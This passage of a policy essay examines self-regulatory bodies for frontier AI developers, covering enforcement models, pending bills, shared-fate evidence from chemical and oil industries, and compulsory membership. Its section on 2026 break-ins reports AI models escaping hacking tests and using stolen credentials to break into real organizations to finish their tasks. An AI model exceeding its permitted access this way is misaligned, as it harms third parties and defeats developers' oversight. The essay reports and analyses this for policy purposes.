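The model probably understates the problem for AI. The customers it describes suffer from weak enforcement and can leave, which gives the SRO some reason to investigate. Victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon may never have bought anything from the developer, so they have no business to take elsewhere. An AI body might also weaken customers' own checks on developers. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that an SRO's investigations can crowd out reputational penalties for agents and leave customers worse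 off. A bank that now asks a developer hard questions about its AI model might stop asking once an industry body has approved the model.

### When the threat is hard to believe

The example can be extended to show how credible the government's threat must be. Suppose the SRO thinks the government will respond to weak enforcement with probability *q*. If it investigates 32 percent of reports, its members can expect 17 − 7*q* points. If it investigates 67 percent, they get 11 for certain. The stricter policy is better for them only if *q* is greater than 6/7, or about 86 percent. If the SRO expected the government to act half the time, it would still choose to investigate 32 percent.

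The fourth power helps here. If the government could also impose a penalty worth 5 points on a lax SRO, the expected payoff from weak enforcement would fall to 17 − 12*q*, and the SRO would choose the stricter policy once *q* passed 50 percent. The exact figures depend on the invented payoffs, but in general, an agency that will often be too busy or too timid to act needs a heavier penalty for the occasions when it does.

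High investigation costs weaken the government backstop even if everyone believes the threat. In another version of Van Koten and Ortmann's game, a government investigation costs 55 points instead of 40. The government would then choose to investigate only 54 percent of reports on its own, so the SRO can satisfy it by investigating 54 percent instead of 67.

For AI, CAISI is the obvious agency to make the threat, but its capacity is in doubt. According to an annotated version of OpenAI's federal plan published by the Institute for Security and Technology, pre-release testing would bind developers only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity".

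FedScoop reports that a House draft from June would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029. That is about a twelfth of FINRA's budget, but CAISI would have far fewer companies to watch. If there were five frontier developers, it would have $20 million for each, while FINRA spends less than $400,000 per member firm. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI would also have to recruit engineers on government pay, which could be harder than paying for their computers.

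An agency may also have enough staff but be unwilling to use them. A government that sees its AI companies as a national asset may hesitate to stop their best models. The Trump administration has been willing to intervene since June, but by mid-October it had not published its framework for AI models. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was therefore unclear which models the framework covered or even who had access to it. In the DeMarzo model, the SRO knows how much enforcement will keep the government away. The proposed Standards Authority would have to guess, and it might put more effort into staying on good terms with the White House than into inspecting its members.

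### Three bills and a leaked draft

The three frontier AI bills in Congress, which Hashim and colleagues compare, would replace some of this guesswork with law. Each bill has a Commerce Department regulator that could become an SRO's supervisor.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
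| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency powers almost immediately |

The revised FRONTIER Act would be the weakest backstop. It would let the government block a dangerous model, but without binding standards, an industry body would have little idea how much enforcement would be enough to prevent a block. The bill does usefully define in law which developers are covered, so an industry body could not decide that itself. The July version defines a frontier developer by the computing power used in training, with higher tiers based on three years of AI spending, according to the Office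 of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

The MONITOR Act would make the threat much more immediate, because a developer could not release a model without approval. But the government would depend on private verifiers for much of its information about the model. If the verifiers were lenient, the government might approve a model it would have rejected after its own tests.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. They would still miss things. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at nuclear plants, but it learned only from a tip that operators were sleeping at Peach Bottom. Still, an agency with its own evaluators has a better chance of noticing when an industry inspector has been too lenient with a developer. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's capabilities grow and require a specified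 level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, even if both the agency and the industry body had failed to catch the problem.

The bill's main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. An industry body could be useful in the meantime, since developers would know that the government could halt a model but would not yet have government standards to follow. The bill is also unfinished. Beyer said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that he and his colleagues were still seeking comments on the text.

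All three bills leave stronger state laws in place, which provides a second backstop if the federal one fails. This is a recent change. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, which liked the July version of the FRONTIER Act, that version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that would have made the federal threat less credible. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes three main criticisms of the draft. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. To block a model, the department would have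 to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department. The draft would require the court to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic understandably wanted a court involved, because it had lost the use of its best models to export controls in June. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Anthropic later said it would revise the wording that overrode state laws. But making the government win a lawsuit before it can act lowers *q* a great deal, particularly when the evidence is technical and the model is already on sale. It would be better to let the agency block a model first and give the developer a quick appeal.

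### The SEC or the Commerce Department

The Bessent plan would reportedly make the SEC the supervisor, while all three bills choose Commerce. The SEC has by far the most experience supervising private regulators, including reviewing their rules, hearing appeals and noticing when they are protecting their members. The Council on Foreign Relations paper says a body under the SEC could be a reasonable choice, but it also identifies a problem that FINRA has never had. Tests of frontier models will produce findings that are themselves national security secrets, and a body with early access to every developer's models would be a major target for spies.

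Thomas considers it a serious weakness that the SEC lacks both the technical expertise to judge cyber or biological tests and the security-clearance system to handle them. He prefers the Commerce Department because CAISI is already there. He would split CAISI in two. Its model testing and its coordination with other agencies would become a new supervisor within the department, while its work on standards, foreign models and international coordination would stay at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator.

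Commerce's drawback is that its traditional job is to promote American industry. The SEC's formal independence would once have been a strong reason to choose it over Commerce, but the president can now remove the leaders of such agencies at will. Thomas also considers a new agency, which would have no old habits to overcome but could take years to set up.

Commerce looks like the better choice. An agency that cannot test a model cannot tell whether the industry body tested it properly, and teaching CAISI's engineers to supervise an SRO is probably easier than building a classified AI laboratory at the SEC. But Commerce should hire some of the SEC's SRO specialists, because technical skill won't help it recognize a rule that mainly protects incumbents.

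### Should the government write the standards itself?

Jacobs introduced the SAFE AI outline by saying that "No industry gets to police itself". Brokers and power companies do, under supervision, but many safety advocates share her view. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged the Senate to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding standards. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models and could not be trusted to write rules for public safety.

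A supervised SRO meets this demand only if the supervisor can rewrite its rules. If the agency can only accept or reject them, the industry's draft will usually be the starting point, and an understaffed agency may settle for it.

The backstop works only if the government could do the SRO's job itself, and a government that can do that job may not need an SRO. FINRA is still worth having because it spares the SEC from examining thousands of brokerages, but the case for an AI SRO would be weaker. The annotated OpenAI plan suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors.

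The best reason to involve private testers, given in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, is that adequate tests don't exist yet. Much of the strongest independent work comes from a few small organizations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that have to negotiate for access to models. Licensing private verifiers could bring more money and talent into the field. But getting private help with measurement doesn't require letting developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

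The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would separate the two jobs. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while AI companies would fund shared testing equipment. An SRO could fit this arrangement if the government set the limits on risk and the SRO developed the tests and inspected developers against them. The SRO would have less power than Google or Hassabis proposed, but it would keep its advantages in pay and speed.

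## Shared fate among firms and whether AI developers have it

Nuclear operators accepted INPO's inspectors partly because they feared each other's accidents. They had a shared fate, meaning that one firm's accident could seriously harm all the others. If AI developers have one too, they may police one another willingly, and an AI enforcement body could achieve more before Congress acts.

The argument has four premises:

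1. An accident at one firm harms all the others.
2. The firms know this.
3. Each firm can see how carefully the others behave.
4. The expected harm from accidents exceeds what firms gain by cutting corners.

The conclusion that firms will police one another can be false even when all four premises are true, because the harm may be large for the industry as a whole but too small to make any single firm act.

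### When shared fate is not enough

Suppose one of six developers is deciding whether to skip a safety test. Skipping it would gain the developer 10 points by getting its model to market sooner, but would add 5 percentage points to the chance of an accident. In an accident, that developer would lose 100 points and each of its five rivals would lose 60. The expected loss from skipping the test is therefore 5 points for the developer and 3 for each rival, or 20 in total. That is twice the gain, so the industry would be better off if the developer ran the test. But the developer counts only its own expected loss of 5 points, which is less than its gain of 10, so it skips the test.

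A rival could prevent this by paying 4 points for inspections, but it would be spending 4 to save 3. The five rivals could split the bill at 0.8 points each, except that each would prefer to let the others pay. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this free riding among the main challenges for self-regulation. The result depends heavily on how much an accident costs the rivals:

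| Net cost of an accident to each rival | Each rival's expected loss | Would one rival pay 4 points to prevent it? | Would five rivals gain by sharing the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Yes, if nobody else will | Yes |
| 60 | 3 | No | Yes |
| −10 (a gain) | −0.5 | No | No |

In the last row, each rival still loses 60 points from the accident through new regulation and lost trust, but gains 70 points from customers who leave the disgraced developer. The rivals then have no commercial reason to prevent the accident.

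Inspections also need to be backed by sanctions. Skipping the test leaves the developer 5 points ahead, so the expected sanction must be more than 5 points. If inspectors catch only half of the skipped tests, each sanction must be more than 10 points.

### Chemical accidents and rivals' share prices

On December 3, 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Union Carbide's chairman said the leak was an issue for the whole industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) tested whether investors agreed.

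They found 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000, each of which injured or killed someone, and followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each one. They compared each share's return with the return that its usual relationship to the stock market would predict. The company responsible for an accident lost about 1 percent of its value on average. The loss to other companies with operations in the same branch of the industry depended on the period:

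- Before Bhopal, they lost about 0.3 percent.
- Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, they lost about 1.1 percent.
- After that, when the industry had begun a safety program called Responsible Care, they lost almost nothing.

In the years after Bhopal, an accident at another company's plant cost a company about as much, in percentage terms, as an accident at its own plant did on average over the two decades. This is good evidence that shared fate exists and that a disaster can intensify it. The estimate for the years before Bhopal is less certain because only about 4 percent of the observations come from that period.

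The last period is harder to interpret. Barnett and King found that the time since Bhopal did not predict the losses, which suggests that fading memories of the disaster don't explain the improvement. They found that the improvement came from accidents at member companies, which hurt the rest of the industry less than before. Members got no extra protection when another company had an accident, so a company that stayed out benefited just as much as one that joined.

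Barnett and King think the program worked mainly through communication, although they did not measure this directly. Members gave thousands of plant tours and met local officials, and their trade association spent millions on advertising. A city manager who had toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears. The program does not seem to have worked by making members much cleaner, since earlier studies had found that they cut pollution no faster than other firms.

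Companies that suffer from each other's accidents have a reason to prevent them, but they also have a reason to make the public mind them less, which may be cheaper. This is a serious problem for the shared-fate argument. A self-regulatory body for AI developers could satisfy its members by reassuring the public after each sandbox escape, even as the escapes continued.

### Why offshore drillers did not get an INPO

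The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 harmed an industry much more directly. The explosion killed 11 workers and released more than four million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The government then stopped work on all deepwater drilling rigs, including those with no connection to BP's well. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which also studied INPO's inspections, wrote that complacency had caused "economic havoc for companies not implicated" in the accident.

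The commission recommended an industry safety institute modeled on INPO, to work alongside a stronger government regulator. It argued that oil companies shared a fate because the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst performers. It also argued that the companies could easily afford such a body, and that government inspectors were unlikely ever to match the industry's expertise. And since the oil belonged to the public, the government could make membership a condition of drilling.

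The Oil Spill Commission also listed reasons why copying INPO would be difficult. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while drillers keep moving to new locations and adopting new technology. Oil companies were more varied and less united than nuclear operators, and they worried that inspectors would expose their secrets to competitors or that cooperation would lead to antitrust claims. But the commission noted that nuclear operators had also been fragmented before Three Mile Island, so an industry can become more united after a shock.

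| | Nuclear power | Offshore oil | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 utilities in 2010 | About 75 operators and more than 1,000 contractors in 2016 | Perhaps a dozen developers |
| Technology | A few known designs | Varies by location | New models every few months |
| Secrets worth hiding from other firms | Few | Many | Many |
| Federal permission to operate | Required | Required | Not required by statute |

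The AI industry would have a small membership, as the nuclear power industry did, which helped INPO. Otherwise AI looks more like the oil industry, and it lacks the licensing that both nuclear power and oil have.

The commission insisted that the new institute be separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group. API also wrote safety standards, and an industry representative told the commission that these increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning a level almost any operator could meet.

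API set up the institute anyway, as the Center for Offshore Safety. In 2016 the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* still called for an independent organization with no advocacy role. It suggested separating the center from API and requiring everyone working offshore to join. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety* (2016), the director replied that the center had already put several of the recommended programs in place, and added, "We'd love for everybody to be a member."

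The specialist blog Bud's Offshore Energy reports that the center's members accounted for 78 percent of offshore oil and gas activity in 2024. Cox, which had by far the most violations that year, was not a member. The blog also finds that the center has not gathered enough data to assess the industry's safety, partly because reporting is voluntary.

Offshore drilling has probably become safer all the same. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) still saw a "culture of minimal regulatory compliance", but a later National Academies assessment, reprinted in Oilwoman Magazine's *Measurement and Management of Systemic Risk*, found considerable though uneven improvement in how most of the industry managed its largest risks. The government had also tightened its rules after the spill, so only part of the improvement can be credited to the center.

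When one firm's accident shut down every deepwater rig in the Gulf, oil companies responded by creating a safety center, but they still kept control of it and left out the worst offender. AI developers have so far experienced no comparable event.

### Who paid for the 2026 break-ins

The best evidence on AI comes from the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to get information that would help them complete the test. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the breach was serious but its immediate consequences were limited.

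Nine days later Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three organizations. The models were doing a "capture the flag" test, a standard exercise in which a model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, but the machines they attacked turned out to be real. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

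Shared fate is hard to separate from ordinary blame when four developers are involved. Barnett and King could measure the harm to chemical companies that had done nothing wrong. But if people trusted Anthropic less in August, they may have been reacting to OpenAI's accident or to Anthropic's own.

Part of the government's response affected the whole industry. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House began by monitoring the OpenAI case. By September, twenty advocacy groups were citing companies' loss of control over unreleased models as a reason for binding standards, which would apply to careful and careless developers alike. The Accord that month included a promise to keep AI tools from hacking, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed it along with the developers.

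Other steps were aimed at particular companies. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents. Axios later reported that people at other AI companies had also received demands for testimony. An investigation can be expensive, but the government imposed nothing like the drilling moratorium. Its June action, taken before any of the break-ins became public, had also targeted particular models. If the government can distinguish between developers, each has less reason to worry about what the others do.

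It is less clear whether customers or investors punished any developer. Share prices are poor evidence for Google and Meta because both earn most of their money from advertising. Customers may also have had few safer options. For example, a customer who switched from OpenAI to Anthropic on July 22 would have learned on July 30 that Anthropic's models had been breaking into companies since April.

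Developers seem to know that they can learn from one another's accidents. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs, and Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organizations, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The review was responsible and useful, but Anthropic was checking its own conduct, which is much easier than confronting a competitor about theirs.

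The break-ins embarrassed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and may have added urgency to their later plan for a Standards Authority, but the idea already existed. Hassabis had proposed a standards body on July 14, a week before OpenAI's disclosure.

### Whether developers can watch each other

The break-ins suggest that developers' failures are hard to detect. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, and the company did not discover them until July. Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything either. Hugging Face did detect the attack on it, but went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. If a developer can overlook its own models' break-ins for three months, its competitors have little chance of spotting them from outside.

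AI developers can test a rival's model once it is on sale, read the rival's published safety framework and hear gossip from people who change jobs. None of this would reliably reveal a skipped evaluation or an overruled safety team, especially for a model that the company uses only internally. INPO solved a similar problem by sending people into control rooms, so an AI body should arguably have inspectors too. Without them, informal peer pressure will be weak because developers can't see enough of what their rivals do.

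### What a developer gains from a rival's accident

Utilities with regional monopolies had little to gain from each other's failures, but AI developers sell to many of the same customers. While Anthropic's best models were offline in June, its competitors had two fewer products to compete against.

A company's trouble can also hurt its rivals. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company making the recall, according to older research that Barnett and King cite. Investors may have taken the defect as a sign of problems with all American cars. AI developers could suffer in the same way if the public decided that their models shared a dangerous flaw, which is more plausible because four companies had similar break-ins. The public could more easily blame a leak of one company's customer data on that company alone.

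The gain from cutting corners is a bigger obstacle, because it is immediate, while the accident may never happen. A developer also would not bear all the losses from a very large accident. Thomas points out that developers will discount the threat of lawsuits over a catastrophe because they could not pay the damages. In the example above, this would be like capping the developer's loss at 100 points when the public loses 10,000.

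### Developers outside the club

An American body would not control every company whose accident could hurt its members. If a model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer, caused a disaster, Congress might restrict American models as well. But Moonshot would not have to accept the body's inspectors or care what Anthropic thought of it. It might even benefit if a backlash in the United States slowed its American competitors.

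Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall those copies the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Someone who misuses a copy may also be hard to trace, so the public may blame AI in general. Open-weight releases could therefore increase the harm that developers do to one another and make that harm harder for an industry body to prevent.

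The chemical program is a warning here because it limited the damage members suffered from their own accidents but didn't protect them from the effects of other companies' accidents. Offshore drilling had the same problem, since Cox was not a member of the center. Voluntary policing works best on the companies that need it least, and covering the others requires some way to compel them.

### Does the risk of catastrophe change the argument?

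Fear of catastrophe might unite developers even if commercial harm doesn't. A chief executive who would not mind a rival's bankruptcy would still fear a pandemic that started with a rival's model. Nate Soares, who told Ortutay and colleagues that the Hugging Face attack was a "warning shot", co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title describes a catastrophe that no developer would escape.

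The shared risk of catastrophe is a strong reason to want rules, but it gives any one developer only a weak reason to slow down alone. Suppose each of six developers adds about one percentage point to the risk. A developer that stops gives up its whole business and only reduces the total from about 6 percent to about 5. Each of the six may also sincerely believe that it is more careful than the others, and conclude that stopping would make the world less safe because its customers and researchers would move to a less careful company.

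The same developer should be willing to give up a great deal for a rule that binds all six. The risk of catastrophe is therefore a much better argument for an enforcement body with compulsory membership than for a voluntary one. It also weakens the industry's claim to write the rules by itself, since everyone else would share the developers' fate.

Developers would also have to agree that the danger is real, and fear of a possible disaster has rarely united an industry. INPO, Responsible Care and the Center for Offshore Safety all followed actual disasters. The 2026 break-ins were much milder. They might still be enough to unite developers, but it would be unwise to plan on it.

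Lawmakers could instead create shared fate. Thomas describes a proposal under which developers that joined a government-certified private body would gain protection from lawsuits. If one member's safety failure led the government to withdraw the certification, every member would lose that protection. Each developer would have a reason to choose a strict body and watch its other members closely. Thomas objects that some of these bodies might have only a few members, which would weaken peer pressure.

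Collective punishment could also give every member a reason to hide a serious failure, since all of them would lose protection if it came to light. Even competitors' employees who noticed the failure during a peer review would have a reason to keep quiet. A better version would let a developer keep its protection if it promptly reported another member's failure to the government.

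## Making membership compulsory for every firm

If a firm can leave an industry body, the body cannot impose a penalty larger than the value of belonging. Suppose membership is worth 8 points to a developer, in reputation and shared information. The developer will pay a fine of 5 points but will resign rather than pay 12. In the earlier example of the skipped safety test, a sanction had to exceed 10 points to deter a developer that inspectors would catch half the time. The body could therefore punish small lapses but could not impose aFine large enough to deter skipping the test. Once the worst offender leaves, the other members must compete with a rival that no longer pays for the tests, so they have a reason to leave too.

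There are three main ways to stop firms from escaping:

| Form of compulsion | Example | What happens to a firm that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A statute applies the rules to everyone | NERC | It loses its vote but must still obey |
| Membership works as a license | FINRA | It can no longer trade for the public |
| Someone controls a thing the firm needs | INPO, and the NASD before 1983 | It pays more, or loses access |

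NERC's version is the hardest to escape because a power company can be fined even if it never joined. FINRA can also put a broker out of business by expelling it, a sanction NERC lacks. The third version is weaker because a firm may find a substitute or do without. A nuclear operator that quit INPO would risk trouble with its insurer but would keep its federal license.

### How brokers lost the choice

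The 1938 law that led to the NASD did not require dealers to join, but it let the NASD forbid members to offer outside dealers better prices or terms than they offered the public. Most dealers could not make a profit on those terms. By the end of 1962 the NASD had 4,771 members, or 83 percent of registered firms (Jennings, 1964, *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry*). The pressure did not work on some large sellers of mutual funds and real estate syndicates, which sold directly to the public and had little need of other dealers.

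A major SEC study in 1963 recommended compulsory membership. Congress compromised the next year by letting firms choose between joining the NASD and being regulated directly by the SEC. Shad (1983), who chaired the SEC, told Congress that some brokers affiliated with insurance companies had wanted direct regulation because they feared Wall Street firms would dominate the NASD. By 1983 only 12 percent of eligible firms were using that option.

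Shad said these firms faced basically the same requirements and fees as NASD members. But the SEC had to run a second inspection system for a small minority of firms, and an internal study found that keeping the two systems equal would take even more staff. Shad also argued that SROs could set ethical standards better than the SEC and could oversee some conduct that the SEC couldn't reach.

The NASD made switching easy by waiving its entry fees and most of its exams, and the largest outside firms agreed to join before they had to. In June 1983 Congress ended the SEC program, and the SEC (1984) reported that the program's 600 firms had moved under the NASD's authority.

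The mandate covered nearly every firm, but inspections were still uneven. *Securities and Exchange Commission Oversight of Self Regulation* (1986), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, said that SEC checks had found hundreds of violations that SROs had missed. It also said that the number of registered brokers grew by 64 percent between 1980 and 1984, while the SEC's staff for overseeing SROs shrank by 9 percent.

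Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who wrote the Washington Examiner essay on a FINRA for AI, treats 1983 as a precedent for starting with voluntary membership and making it compulsory later. The precedent is weaker than it looks because, after 1964, a broker outside the NASD was still directly regulated by the SEC, whereas a developer that stayed out of a voluntary AI body would have no comparable regulator.

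### An exemption that outlived its purpose

One group of brokers stayed outside the NASD, and later FINRA, for another four decades. In 1965 the SEC had exempted exchange members that had no customer accounts and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading elsewhere. The exemption suited people who worked on the floor of a single exchange. In 1976 the SEC stopped counting toward that limit any income from trades that a firm made for itself through another broker. Decades later, high-speed trading firms used the exemption to trade across the whole market.

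The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023) counts 64 brokers outside FINRA in April 2023. That month they traded about $405 billion of listed shares off the exchanges, 5.6 percent of the total, and one firm accounted for more than half of the $405 billion. SEC chair Gary Gensler called the exemption that let them stay outside FINRA "older than the cell phone era". The SEC first proposed narrowing it in 2015, adopted the change in 2023 and gave firms until September 2024 to comply. Nine years would be too long for an AI body to close a gap in its coverage, so its supervisor would need the power to change the membership rules quickly.

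### Who is outside now

The Frontier Model Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its *Membership* page. Its news page listed no new members between May 2024, when Amazon and Meta joined, and September 2026. Elon Musk's xAI is the most prominent American developer that is not a member, and China's leading developers are not members either.

The Forum looks for members with "a proven commitment to AI safety and security". That rule is sensible for a club, but an enforcement body most needs to cover the companies that would fail it. Companies that stay out may still accept scrutiny. In May 2026 xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to its models, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). A developer may accept a government inspector more readily than a club of its rivals, as the insurance companies' brokers did in 1964.

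Without a statute, an AI body could make membership compulsory only by controlling something that developers need. Insurance looks unpromising. Thomas points out that even the nuclear industry's private insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, and that cyber insurers struggled for decades to judge digital risks. Government contracts matter much more to some developers than to others. Computing power is the strongest candidate, since nobody can train a frontier model without it. California's failed SB 1047 would have put duties on companies that supply it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But no supplier could cut off a developer that owns its data centers, as Google does.

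### Where to draw the line

A compulsory body needs a legal definition of the firms it covers. Thomas's July plan would start with the same threshold as Google, 10^26 training operations, which only a handful of models on the market exceeded. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach that number.

A developer can estimate this count before training starts, which is its main advantage. But Thomas concedes that it measures the size of the training run, not what the model can do. Suppose a dangerous skill now takes 2 × 10^26 operations to produce. If better methods cut that by three-quarters, another company could build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 and would not have to join the body. Computing also gets cheaper, so a fixed number would gradually bring in smaller companies whose models were no longer near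 the frontier.

Financial criteria have different gaps. Anthropic's white paper proposes a combination of financial triggers for each company, which would be hard for a large company to avoid but could miss a small laboratory with a powerful model. Thomas wants the body to include startups that build new frontier models, partly so that they can vote on its rules. His July plan drops the financial criteria he proposed in April but lets the government designate individual companies that have plainly organized themselves to evade the rules.

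A capability test, which Thomas, Google and Hassabis all favor in the long run, would measure the right thing. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it, and a company outside the body has no duty to submit one. A two-step rule would help. Any company planning a training run above a fairly low number of operations would have to report it and let CAISI test the resulting model. Only companies whose models showed dangerous capabilities would then have to join.

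The definition also has to specify which activities bring a company under the rules. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* warns that separate legal categories for developers and deployers would let companies pass responsibility back and forth. It proposes covering whoever provides a model to the public instead. That would prevent companies from shifting responsibility, but it would not cover a developer's best model if the developer used it only internally.

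Like Thomas, Hoefer would keep existing members from setting the membership threshold to suit themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Thomas replies that compliance costs are trivial for anyone spending billions of dollars on computing. He is probably right about frontier companies, but his answer depends on the threshold staying high enough to exempt smaller developers.

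Members could also narrow the list of harms that the body polices. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, objects that Google's plan limits its new regulator to dramatic dangers such as cyberattacks and leaves everyday harms, such as automated decisions about workers, mostly to existing law. A body for frontier risks needs a limited job, but Congress should set the limits rather than the members.

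### Foreign and open-weight models

Thomas would apply the rules to foreign developers without giving them a vote, because their staff could not get the security clearances needed for some cyber and biological tests, and Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules. He notes that foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they did not help write.

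For a closed foreign model, which runs on its developer's servers or a partner's, he would regulate the American companies that provide access to it. Cloud providers, resellers and businesses that build products on the model could not offer access until the SRO had certified the US version. The foreign developer would then have a commercial reason to cooperate, because it would lose most of its American business customers if it refused.

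Open-weight models are harder, because the developer may have nothing to gain from complying. Thomas would put the burden on whoever deploys the model in the United States:

- The supervisor would keep a registry of approved open-weight models, which it would test at public expense so that each user did not have to repeat the work.
- If a model failed, a company could propose fixes and pay for a new test.
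- Companies could deploy only registered models, and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not retrained them to weaken safeguards or add dangerous capabilities.

Thomas admits that no scheme can fully solve the problem, because a determined person can get around blocks on a foreign service or run a downloaded model on private hardware. He takes some comfort that businesses account for most use and, in his view, much of the risk. They may account for much of the risk of accidents, but a criminal planning a cyberattack is unlikely to rent a registered model from a law-abiding cloud provider. Hassabis told Axios in July that today's cyber capabilities, along with much worse biological and nuclear ones, could be in open-source models within 18 months, beyond any government's control.

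If he is right, the most valuable time to test an open-weight model is before its release. Congress can require American developers to test before release, but it can't require Chinese developers to do so. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes that it is unclear why China would listen to an American standards body.

Google's long-term answer is reciprocity, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts the others' approvals. Gondwe worries that countries with few AI specialists would end up adopting American standards that ignored their own concerns, such as models that work badly in local languages. Reciprocity also requires each government to trust the others' tests, which would be especially difficult for the American and Chinese governments.

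### When rivals agree to hold back

If three developers agree not to release any model until it passes a shared biological test, the agreement might benefit everyone, but it is also a promise among competitors to keep products off the market. Courts applying antitrust law are suspicious of such promises. The developers' good intentions might not protect them, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

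Punishing outsiders is also risky. The New York Stock Exchange once ordered its members to cut their private wires to a nonmember dealer without giving him a hearing. As Jennings recounts, the Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that this violated the antitrust laws. The NASD's pricing rule also put outsiders at a disadvantage, but Congress had authorized it. If the companies behind the proposed Standards Authority agreed to deny computing power to a developer that failed their tests, their position would be much closer to the exchange's than to the NASD's.

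The most secure solution is the one Thomas proposes, a statute that exempts cooperation on safety. The exemption should be narrow. It could protect members when they follow a safety rule that the supervisor has approved after public comment, but not when they discuss prices, customers or salaries. Hassabis wants the body to be able to arrange a coordinated slowdown. That needs even more care because the companies could profit from restricting supply, so the supervisor should have to order the slowdown and set an end date.

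Until Congress acts, Thomas would rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry. The act gives competitors a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under a government-sponsored agreement. This would deal with much of the antitrust problem, but a developer could still refuse to sign or later withdraw. His proposed limit on federal purchases might keep a developer with large government contracts in the agreement, but one that sold mainly to consumers could leave as soon as it failed a test.

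## Who sits on the board and who pays

When membership in an industry body is compulsory, a firm cannot escape an expensive rule by resigning, so it has more reason to try to control the body from the inside. Whether the body stays independent depends on who chooses its board, who pays its staff, and where board members and staff used to work and hope to work next.

### Three boards

| | FINRA | NERC | INPO |
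|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 industry governors, chief executive | Independent trustees and the chief executive | Mostly chief executives of member companies |
| Who chooses it | Firms elect seven industry governors; the board appoints the other governors | A committee of power companies, customers and government representatives | The members |
| Who pays | Member firms | Electricity users, through their utilities | Member companies |
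| Who approves the budget | FINRA's board | FERC | INPO's board |

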